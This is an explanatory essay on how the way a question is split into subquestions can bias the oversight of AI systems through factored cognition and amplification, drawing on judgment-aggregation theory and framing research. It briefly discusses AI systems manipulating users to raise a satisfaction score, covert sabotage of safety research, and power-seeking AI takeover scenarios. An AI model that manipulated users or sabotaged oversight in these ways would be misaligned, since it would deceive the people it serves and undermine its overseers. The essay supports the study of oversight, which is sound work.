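# How the way a question is split into subquestions passes on the biases of whoever splits it

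## How can splitting up a question carry a bias?

Question decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and combining their answers. Several AI safety proposals use it to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. The decomposer, the person or model that splits the question, chooses the subquestions, their wording and their order. Those choices can push the final answer in one direction even when every subquestion is answered correctly.

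### Why overseers split questions

Training an AI system for a task requires someone or something to judge how well it does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses harder tasks, some of which it calls "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot carry out such a task or take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Waiting for results can be very slow, since the merits of a public transit design may take ten years to show. A system trained on an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, may learn to manipulate the users if it pursues that measure hard.

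With decomposition, an overseer (the person whose judgment is meant to supervise the system) who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge small parts of it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes supervising very large public deliberations by repeatedly dividing the task until a human could reliably oversee each subtask. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more guarded, expecting that some parts will themselves be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They think splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how far that holds for research on making AI systems safe.

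### Factored cognition and amplification

The general idea is called factored cognition. In May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought presented it as a hypothesis to investigate. The hypothesis is that people can solve difficult problems by combining many small pieces of work, with each contributor seeing little beyond their own piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You first consider which questions you could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. You then imagine that during those minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but you get its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 workers, and further levels can be added. In a later tutorial, Ought calls programs that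 describe how to break down a task "recipes".

Christiano and his co-authors turned amplification into a way of training a model. In their method, H is a human expert and X is the model being trained. One round goes as follows.

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of these, H writes an answer A to the original question.
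4. X trains on many such pairs of Q and A, until it can produce by itself roughly what H and the copies produced together.
5. H starts again, now with a better X to delegate to.

To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. This second model then takes H's place and generates most of the training data.

This design has no outside scoring rule. The goal is "implicit", as Christiano and colleagues put it, in how the human coordinates the copies, so nothing outside the procedure can show that a split was slanted. X learns only from finished pairs of question and answer, and the subquestions are dropped in training, so a slant in H's subquestions could survive in X's answers after the subquestions are gone. The experiments in the 2018 paper cannot show whether this happens, because they used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding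 the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the place of H. Christiano and colleagues noted that the results gave no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Three places where error can enter

Every scheme of this kind has a decomposer that writes the subquestions, answerers that respond to them, and a recombination step that turns the responses into an answer to the original question. One person or model may do more than one of these jobs. In an experiment from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split each item into almost nine subtasks on average, proposed an answer to each and rated its confidence. Where its confidence fell below 0.8, a human participant supplied an answer. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final response.

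Combining the answers to subquestions can fail even when nobody gets a fact wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, each offering some evidence that a new AI system is not secretly working against its developers. If all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave, a reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

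The decomposer makes a different kind of error, leaving out questions that the answerers then never get to consider. Some of the items in the study by Xu and colleagues asked whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini split these conversations up by their surface content, so a chat about gardening yielded subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. On the three sets of deception items, people who used the split did no better than people who worked without help, whereas on a set of reading-comprehension questions they gained 25 percentage points. Few of the deception subtasks reached a human (between 2 and 4 per cent in two of the three sets), because the model was confident in its answers to the questions it had chosen. Xu and colleagues base this explanation on their own reading of a small number of items. They also compared the split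 only with no split, so the study illustrates the omission well but doesn't measure its effect against a better split.

### A test for transmitted bias

Measuring that cost takes a stricter comparison. Keep the facts, the answerers and the combining rule as they are, change only the split, and see whether the final answer moves. In symbols, let D be a list of subquestions q₁, …, qₙ in a given order, let a(q) be the response that the answerers give to q on the available facts, and let R be the rule that combines the responses. The final answer is then

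V(D) = R(a(q₁), …, a(qₙ)).

If a and R stay the same but V(D) differs from V(D′), where D′ is another reasonable list of subquestions, the split caused the difference. R has to be a rule that applies to any list, such as "follow the majority", because otherwise it would change along with the questions.

A person or model splits questions in a biased way when, across many questions, their habits in choosing subquestions lead towards the same kind of answer more often than the facts warrant. A single case in which two splits lead to different answers does not amount to a bias. The difference may be noise, or the second list may be better, for example because it includes a question that brings out a neglected fact, in which case the answer should change. When there is a bias, it can pass from whoever wrote the subquestions to the conclusion, even if those who answer them do not share it.

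Real studies seldom meet these conditions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks related to AI oversight. On questions that Google's model Gemini got wrong, panels of three unaided raters gave the right answer 36.2% of the time. When raters worked through subtasks that Gemini had written, the figure was 21.8%, even though accuracy over all questions rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. Gemini had also filled in answers for the raters to review, for 96% of the subtasks on one dataset, and the researchers describe the comparison as observational. The raters may have gone wrong because of Gemini's questions or because of its answers, and it is impossible to tell which from these data.

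### Should the town close the bridge?

An invented example lets us keep the facts fixed and change only how the question is split. A town council has to decide whether to close an old road bridge to motor traffic. An inspection found rust in two load-bearing beams, but the bridge still meets the legal standard for vehicles up to 7.5 tonnes. Repairs would cost more than the town spends on roads in a year, and a regional fund would pay half. Another bridge crosses the river three kilometres upstream, and the detour would add six minutes to an ambulance journey to the west bank. Traffic has fallen by a fifth in ten years, yet most customers of the shops at the eastern end still arrive over the bridge.

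The council asks a road engineer and a shopkeeper near the bridge to break the question down. Each writes four subquestions, and the same well-informed residents answer both lists. The rule is to choose whichever option has more answers in its favour, closing the bridge or keeping it open.

| Topic | The engineer's list | The shopkeeper's list |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Did the inspection find rust in load-bearing beams? Yes. | Does the bridge meet the legal standard for cars and ambulances? Yes. |
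| Money | Would repairs cost more than a year's road budget? Yes. | Would outside money pay for half of the repairs? Yes. |
| Detour | Is there another bridge within five kilometres? Yes. | Would ambulances take longer to reach the west bank? Yes. |
| Use | Has traffic over the bridge fallen? Yes. | Do most of the shops' customers arrive over the bridge? Yes. |
| Result | Close it, 4 to 0 | Keep it open, 4 to 0 |

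All eight answers are true. Both lists cover safety, money, the detour and use, and a councillor who saw only one list would probably find it sensible. The facts, the residents and the rule are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes from the split alone.

The bias in this example comes mostly from what the questions are about. Both safety questions draw on the same inspection report, but one is about the rust and the other is about the legal standard. Each tends to get a short, correct answer that favors one conclusion.

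A split can also carry a bias by *omission*. None of the engineer's four questions is about ambulances, so a resident who knows about the six minutes can't include that in their answers, however honest and careful they are.

The lists could also differ in *how finely they divide* a topic. A shorter list might have one question on the state of the beams, one on the cost of repairs and one on whether closure would inconvenience residents. The count would be two to one for closing the bridge. If the last question were split into separate questions about ambulances, shop customers and school buses, all of which would have to take the detour, the count would become three to two for keeping the bridge open. The town would have learned some detail about an inconvenience it already knew of, but under a simple count that inconvenience would now have three votes instead of one. Giving the three questions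 a single shared vote would undo the effect, but someone would first have to notice that they belong together.

*Order* can matter when one person answers several questions in a row or reads all the answers before deciding. A resident who has just confirmed that there is rust in the beams may take a stricter view of the legal standard. Order cannot matter in this version of the example, because separate people answer the questions and a clerk counts the answers.

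Finally, bias can enter through the *context that each answerer lacks*. Suppose that the resident who gets the rust question sees neither the other questions nor the purpose of the exercise. Contributors in factored cognition normally work in this kind of isolated context, and Ought went on to run experiments with people in that position. If the resident had known that the closure of the bridge depended on the answer, they might have added that the bridge passed its load test despite the rust. Without that context, they write only "yes". Isolation can also reduce bias, because someone who does not know what the decomposer hopes to hear cannot slant the answer to please them.

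A council that suspects a slant can go back to the inspection report and reconsider the whole question, but nobody can do that for the tasks amplification is meant for. Christiano and his co-authors work through an example similar to the bridge, a choice between two designs for a transit system. They divide the question into usefulness, cost and possible risks, then divide the first two again. One of the smaller questions is which routes or groups of users each design would serve badly. They write that where no external measure of quality exists, such a decomposition can be used "to define the task". If the decomposer had left out the question about badly served groups, training on the results would not teach a system to treat those groups' interests as part of a good answer, and no later measurement would correct the omission.

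### Deliberate and unnoticed slant

The test for transmitted bias doesn't depend on intention. The engineer may have listed what engineers look at, and the shopkeeper what shopkeepers worry about, without either meaning any harm. If a campaigner who wanted the bridge closed had deliberately written the same list as the engineer, the count would have been the same.

Intention does matter for finding the slant. A person who tilts a list on purpose has a motive that others can look for, and may give it away under questioning, whereas a decomposer with an unnoticed slant will sincerely defend the list as complete. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar distinction for research by AI systems, between sabotage by a system that covertly pursues its own ends and systematic errors that nobody has noticed. They set sabotage aside and argue that the unnoticed errors could be enough to make an unsafe system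 look safe. Unnoticed slant is also the subject here.

There is some reason to expect slants of this kind particularly when an AI model splits up the question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves a system with the errors that human reviewers tend to miss. By the same reasoning, training a model on people's ratings of how sensible its lists of subquestions look would remove the crude omissions and leave the plausible ones. Asking several copies of the model for separate lists would not help much. The copies share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and lists that agree may all have the same gap.

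## Can the split decide the answer even when every part is answered well?

The engineer's and the shopkeeper's lists led to opposite decisions partly because the residents counted answers, and counting can lead to a bad decision even when every answer is true. Probability theory has better rules for combining answers. A person who follows them and has consistent beliefs reaches the same conclusion from every complete split of a question. So if two complete splits lead to different conclusions, the person's beliefs are inconsistent or the answers were combined incorrectly.

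### Complete splits agree for a coherent reasoner

Suppose the town decides to repair the bridge, and the engineer wants to know how likely the work is to finish before winter. She first splits the question by weather. She gives a dry autumn a probability of 0.6, and thinks the work will finish on time with probability 0.9 in a dry autumn and 0.4 in a wet one. By the law of total probability, she weights each case by how likely it is:

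P(on time) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

She could also split the question by whether the steel arrives on schedule. If she gives that a probability of 0.8, and gives on-time completion a probability of 0.85 if the steel is on schedule and 0.1 if it is late, her answer is again 0.70 (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1).

The two results must match if the engineer is *coherent*, meaning that all her numbers come from one assignment of probabilities to every combination of weather, delivery and completion. P(on time) is then the total probability of the combinations in which the work finishes on time. The two splits add up these same combinations in different groups.

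The chain rule does the same for a claim with several parts. The probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B given A), which equals P(B) × P(A given B). With more parts, each new factor is conditional on all the parts before it. A coherent reasoner can therefore take the parts in any order, merge two of them or divide one further, and still get the same product.

In the earlier notation, V(D) = V(D′) for such a person whenever both lists are complete and R is the rule from probability theory. This guarantees only consistency, so someone with badly mistaken beliefs will get the same wrong answer from every split.

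Real decompositions depart from the benchmark in several ways. Answerers often reply with yes or no instead of a probability. Several people answer, and their beliefs may be inconsistent with one another. An answerer in an isolated context may estimate P(B) when the rule needs P(B given A). These departures can change the conclusion even if each answerer's own beliefs are consistent and every question is worded neutrally.

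### Three judges and one contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes a well-known example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993). A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges think as follows.

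| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings. If the court votes on liability itself, which List and Pettit call the conclusion-driven approach, the defendant wins by two to one. Under the premise-driven approach, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court derives the verdict from those two results. The defendant then loses because a majority supports each premise, though only Judge 3 belongs to both majorities.

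Voting on each part separately can even commit a group to an answer that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has two votes out of three, so the premise-driven approach commits the group to making it.

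Legal scholars call the conflict between the two procedures the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit draw a more general lesson, the discursive dilemma: majority votes on connected questions can produce a set of collective judgments that contradict one another, even when no individual contradicts himself. Mongin (2012) insists on keeping the two problems apart, and traces most of the later theory to the dilemma. List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They look for a procedure that

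- accepts any combination of rational individual views,
- gives every person's judgment the same weight, and
- treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of votes always has the same result.

No procedure that meets these conditions can always produce collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. A group can give up completeness, for example, by requiring very large majorities, which leaves many questions undecided.

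Most question decomposition does not treat propositions equally. The group settles the subquestions, and the answer to the main question follows from them. When the subquestions are answered in isolated contexts, nobody finds out whether the answerers would have decided the main question differently. List and Pettit consider this workable where people agree on which propositions should serve as premises, but they add that there is no independent way to identify those propositions. One person may settle the atomic claims and accept whatever follows, while another is surer of the compound claim and revises the atomic ones to fit. Whoever writes the subquestions decides for everyone which claims to settle first.

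Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The court then reaches the correct verdict at the following rates.

| The facts | Premise-driven | Conclusion-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the parts makes the court more likely to find liability, whether or not the defendant is in fact liable. The decision to split therefore favours one side even if the judges are equally competent and no subquestion is slanted.

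List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments, but a similar gap can arise with probabilities. Suppose one judge gives 0.9 to a valid contract and 0.1 to a breach given a contract, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each judge puts liability at 0.09. If the court averages their answers to each part and then multiplies, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost three times what either judge believes. If it averages their final estimates instead, it gets 0.09.

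### Who gains by choosing the propositions?

A chair who understands the dilemma can use it. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank board that settles disagreements by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members think they won't. He replaces that question on the agenda with two others.

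| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board now accepts that the economy will grow and that growth means rising prices. Without lying or changing anyone's mind, the chair has therefore committed the board to the view that prices will rise, which two of its three members reject.

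Dietrich then works out which voting procedures would be immune. He calls the set of propositions up for judgment the agenda, and treats two agendas as equivalent if the same further propositions can be built from both. Equivalent agendas, he writes, represent "essentially the same decision problem, but framed differently". The weakest kind of immunity he considers for all propositions on the agenda requires that changing the agenda cannot reverse the group's verdict on any proposition that appears on both the old and new agendas. A stronger kind also protects verdicts that the group has only implied, such as the board's view on prices in the example.

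A group can have either kind of immunity only by giving up a lot. For the weaker kind, it must settle each proposition by looking only at the votes on that proposition. If its verdicts must also be consistent and respect unanimous views, then on agendas with dense enough logical connections the only procedure left is dictatorship, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. The three propositions in the contract case are not connected densely enough for this result. But the stronger kind of immunity is impossible in the contract case, and on every other agenda with more than one real issue, unless the group accepts a dictator or a procedure that returns the same verdict whatever its members think.

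The discursive dilemma doesn't arise if a question can be put as a series of thresholds on one quantity. For example, a board might vote on whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2%, at most 3% and so on. Each of these propositions implies the next. Majority votes on them cannot contradict one another, because they match the views of the member whose estimate is in the middle.

These theorems show that an agenda setter has *opportunities* to change the result under almost any acceptable procedure. They don't show how often real groups vote in the patterns that make a reversal possible. Dietrich also doesn't model the setter's motives, although he thinks it clear that many setters would use such opportunities, for instance if they wanted a certain verdict whatever the members believed. The chair in his example benefits because he knows how the others will vote and picks his propositions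 accordingly. A decomposer without that knowledge may cause a reversal by accident, but would need a consistent habit to create a bias, such as splitting the claims they doubt but not the ones they accept.

The model also assumes that each member judges a proposition the same way whatever else is on the agenda. Dietrich points out that an agenda setter would have more ways to manipulate the outcome if that assumption failed. His results therefore cover only cases where the agenda doesn't change members' opinions.

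### Rules that require every step to pass

The number of parts matters most when the combining rule demands success on all of them. Consider an argument in five steps, which an overseer accepts only if reviewers approve every step. All five steps are valid, and reviewers approve a valid step with probability 0.9. If their errors are independent, the argument survives with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

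The overseer rejects a sound argument about four times in ten, even though the reviewers judge nine in ten steps correctly. If the author had written the same argument in two steps, it would have passed with probability 0.81, and in ten steps with probability 0.35. Ought used a weakest-link rule of this kind in its experiments.

Strictness is meant to stop bad arguments. Suppose one of the five steps is invalid, and reviewers approve an invalid step with probability 0.1 and a valid one with probability 0.9. The argument then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.07. With ten steps, one of them invalid, it would pass with probability 0.04. Adding valid steps lowers the pass rates of sound and unsound arguments by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one. Under these assumptions, splitting an argument into more steps makes the overseer less likely to accept it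 but doesn't help the overseer tell good arguments from bad ones.

Splitting an argument into more steps can still help if it makes each step easier to judge, as proponents of factored cognition hope. But the improvement has to be large. If reviewers approve a valid single step with probability 0.9, they would have to approve each step of a sound five-step argument with probability about 0.98 for it to pass as often. They would reject fewer sound arguments than this calculation suggests if their mistakes tended to fall on the same arguments. If the steps don't become that much easier to judge and the mistakes don't cluster in this way, anyone who prefers the outcome that follows from rejection can make rejection more likely by asking for more steps.

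The same multiplication appears in forecasts. Suppose that an event requires six stages, and that a forecaster gives each stage a probability of 0.8. If the stages are independent, the event has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 0.26. But stages in a forecast often have common causes. A project that has passed its early tests is probably a good project, and so more likely to pass the later ones. If the first stage has a probability of 0.8 and each later stage has 0.95 *given* that the earlier ones succeeded, the chain rule gives

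0.8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.62.

The two calculations can describe the same stages, since each stage may have an overall probability of 0.8 and still be much more likely after earlier successes. If six stages each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all six succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how their outcomes are related. Ignoring these relationships makes a chain of requirements look too unlikely, but it had the opposite effect with the ten safety papers described earlier.

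### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this kind of mistaken forecast the "multiple stage fallacy". A wiki entry of that name describes how someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. The alleged problem is that this method can make almost any claim look unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

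Its main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. According to the entry, a low forecast may have been reasonable in August, and the likelier mistake was in the later stages, where Silver should have imagined a world in which Trump had already passed four. The comparison is suggestive, but traders in March also knew how Trump had passed those stages, which no forecaster could have known in August.

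Three separate errors can produce the small number.

1. The forecaster uses the wrong conditional probabilities. Even people who know the chain rule find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when they only imagine that the early stages have succeeded.
2. The forecaster overlooks other routes to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.
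3. People shy away from extreme probabilities. If they seldom go above 80 or 90%, a long enough list will bring any product close to zero.

The third error can transmit the decomposer's bias because it makes the answer depend on the number of questions. Suppose that each of six stages has a true conditional probability of 0.95, so the outcome has a probability of 0.74, and that an answerer moves every estimate one fifth of the way towards 0.5. The answerer gives 0.69 when asked about the whole outcome. When asked about the stages, the answerer gives 0.86 for each, and the product is 0.40. The answerer's habit is the same in both cases, but the decomposer determines how many times it enters the calculation. The wiki entry points out that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

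Yudkowsky advises giving up the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology". *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the related claim that multiplying probabilities for successive stages gives systematically low answers, even when the probabilities are conditional. Its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

A person who wants a high number can split a question in the opposite way, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Instead of requirements, they list alternative routes to the outcome, any one of which would be enough. Six independent routes at 10% each give the outcome a probability of 47%. If each route really has a probability of 3%, and the answerer said 10% because very small numbers felt overconfident, the correct figure is 17%. Reluctance to use extreme numbers therefore raises the final probability when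 the question is split into alternative routes, although it lowers it when the question is split into requirements.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known target of this charge in AI safety is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It breaks down the possibility that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070 into a series of premises. In the table, each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

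| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
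| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Yudkowsky has called the original figure an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, praised the report's reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the number "much too low".

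Carlsmith anticipated the charge. He conditions each premise on the earlier ones, so he avoids the simple mistake of treating them as independent. He grants that he may not have imagined the earlier premises vividly enough, and that a reluctance to give high probabilities would make the result depend on how many premises there are. He also accepts that catastrophe could come by other routes, for instance if someone built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

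He defends his approach by arguing that the alternatives have problems too. People who use a short argument, or guess at the conclusion directly, can overlook how many separate things must go wrong. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

To test whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He also reversed both versions to estimate the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe, and got about 95% each time. This is the right sort of test, but it is weak here because the same person gave all the answers, was used to thinking in six premises, and tried to keep the numbers consistent. Carlsmith himself says it probably does little to remove such biases. Even so, the test reveals a small inconsistency. The unrounded products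 are 5.1% for six premises and 4.6% for three, but any scenario that satisfies the six also satisfies the three, so the three-premise product should be at least as high. The gap is far too small to matter for the conclusion, given that Carlsmith's own low and high estimates run from about 1% to about 40%, but it shows that comparing two splits can catch an inconsistency that neither reveals alone.

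Listing the probabilities also helps readers locate their disagreement, which a bare estimate of 5% would not let them do. If a reader sets the first two premises to 100%, the result rises only to about 10%. Critics who think the risk is far higher must therefore believe that the middle premises are much more likely than Carlsmith does, or that many catastrophes could happen in ways his list doesn't cover.

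A bias towards 50% doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. If Carlsmith had moved his first five estimates one fifth of the way towards 50%, undoing this would raise the product from 5.1% to about 5.5%. The correction is small because two of the five estimates are below 50%, so undoing the shift would lower them. To show that 5% is badly wrong, a critic has to dispute the premises, for example by arguing that the chance of humanity losing control is much higher than 40% once AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. The possibility of a "multiple-stage fallacy" is a good reason to check an estimate of this form, but it doesn't show that a particular estimate is too low, or by how much.

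Carlsmith's reply doesn't show that his six premises are the right ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* offers them as "chunks" that felt roughly right to him. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers a closely related topic with a different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Different people answering the two lists could reach different totals even if neither group made an arithmetic mistake. Explicit stages let readers challenge each premise, but to challenge the choice of premises, they need a second list for comparison.

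## How do the choice and wording of subquestions steer the answers?

Dietrich's theorems and the engineer's forecast assume that people's judgments stay the same whatever questions they are asked. In practice, the judgments of people and language models are often less stable. The wording of a subquestion can change the answer even when the facts stay the same, which is called a framing effect. A subquestion can also contain an assumption that the answerer accepts without checking. Or the decomposer may choose questions that would get a "yes" whether or not the favoured conclusion is true.

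### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die, and in the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

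Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to the reference point each wording suggests. People tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and to accept them when choosing between losses. The word "saved" makes the survivors look like a gain compared with 600 deaths, while "die" makes the victims look like a loss compared with everyone living.

Whoever splits the question could ask "How many people would the programme save?" or "How many would die under it?" Both questions have correct numerical answers, and the wording need not affect either number. But it could still affect the choice of programme when the answers are recombined, if a person reads the numbers and makes that choice.

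*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated tests of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among the ten that replicated consistently. The two versions of the problem may not be fully equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is part of a line of research that adds or removes this kind of missing information to see how much of the effect depends on it.

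Changing a single verb can also change the answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% said it should forbid them, although both answers oppose the speeches. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, as quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pools later experiments and describes the same pattern, with people inclined to answer "no" to questions about forbidding.

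Klein and colleagues also repeated Rugg's experiment and found that he had underestimated the effect. It varied more between samples than most other effects they tested, but it remained strong across settings. Other wording effects may depend more on the country. *Lack of replication or generalization* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) uses cultural values to explain one of them.

Someone splitting up the question about the town's bridge who wanted to keep cars on it would do better to ask "Should the council forbid cars on the bridge?" than "Should the council allow cars on the bridge?" The wording might not change the decision, though. Among people with an opinion in Rugg's experiment, 75% opposed the speeches when asked about allowing them and 54% when asked about forbidding them, so a majority opposed them either way. A shift of about 20 points reverses a majority vote only when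 opinion is fairly evenly divided.

### Decisions posed one at a time

Splitting a decision can make people choose badly even if the wording of each part is neutral. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two choices together and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

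73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, a combination that gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which is $10 better in both cases, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the two combinations to 86 other people as a single choice, all 86 took the better one.

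The participants in the first version could see both choices, and the instructions encouraged them to consider the two together. Answerers in isolated contexts could not do this. A recombination step that just joined their two choices would produce the worse combination. To avoid this, someone would have to add up the consequences of every combination before anyone chose.

Dividing a gamble into stages has a related effect. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose between them before the game began. The sure $30 was chosen by 74% of people. When the same options were described as a single gamble, with a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect,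 because the $30 looks certain only to someone who ignores the first stage. Chain-rule decompositions contain many questions of the form "Suppose the earlier steps succeed; what then?" The experiments measured preferences, so they give a reason for caution when such a question is about what to do, but they don't show that probability estimates shift in the same way.

### Questions that expect a yes

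Whoever splits a question also chooses what to ask about, and may already have a conclusion in mind. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978), Mark Snyder and William Swann told some participants to find out in an interview whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. Each participant picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Some questions suited a known extravert, such as what they would do to liven up a party. Others suited a known introvert, such as what makes it hard for them to open up to people.

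Participants preferred questions that matched the hypothesis they had been given, and this choice affected the evidence. When interviews took place, listeners who judged the recordings thought the interviewees fitted the interviewer's hypothesis. A shy person who is asked how to liven up a party can give an answer, and will sound less shy in doing so.

Probability theory gives a measure of how much such an answer is worth. For a hypothesis H, it is the likelihood ratio

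P(answer | H) / P(answer | not H).

Suppose that 90% of extraverts and 80% of introverts could give a lively answer to the party question. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a lively answer is very weak evidence of extraversion. Five such answers to independent questions of this kind would raise a probability of 50% to only 64%. An overseer who wrongly believed that just 30% of introverts could answer that way would use a ratio of 3, and the same five truthful answers would raise the probability to above 99%.

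The evidence for Snyder and Swann's conclusion is less secure than the evidence for the wording effects. Klein and colleagues did not include it among their 13 effects, and later work narrowed it. Most of the 26 questions on Snyder and Swann's list assumed that the person had one trait or the other. When Yaacov Trope, Miriam Bassok and Eve Alon let people write their own questions, in *The Questions Lay Interviewers Ask* (1984), few of the questions were leading in this way. Decomposers usually write their own subquestions too, so they probably ask leading ones less often than Snyder and Swann's experiment suggests.

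Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made a broader objection in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They argued that psychologists had confused protecting a belief from contrary evidence with using a "positive test strategy", which means examining cases where the hypothesis predicts that something will be present. Examining such cases can show that the prediction is wrong, and is often the quickest way to find out.

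Suppose 50 of a region's 1,000 bridges are unsafe, and an engineer believes that a pattern of rust identifies them. The pattern appears on 50 bridges, of which 40 are unsafe. If she fully inspects a bridge with the pattern, she has a 20% chance of finding that it is safe. If she inspects one without the pattern, her chance of finding an unsafe bridge that the rule missed is 10 in 950, or about 1%. Positive tests, meaning inspections of bridges with the pattern, are the better way to find errors in her rule here because unsafe bridges are rare and the pattern appears on about as many bridges as are unsafe.

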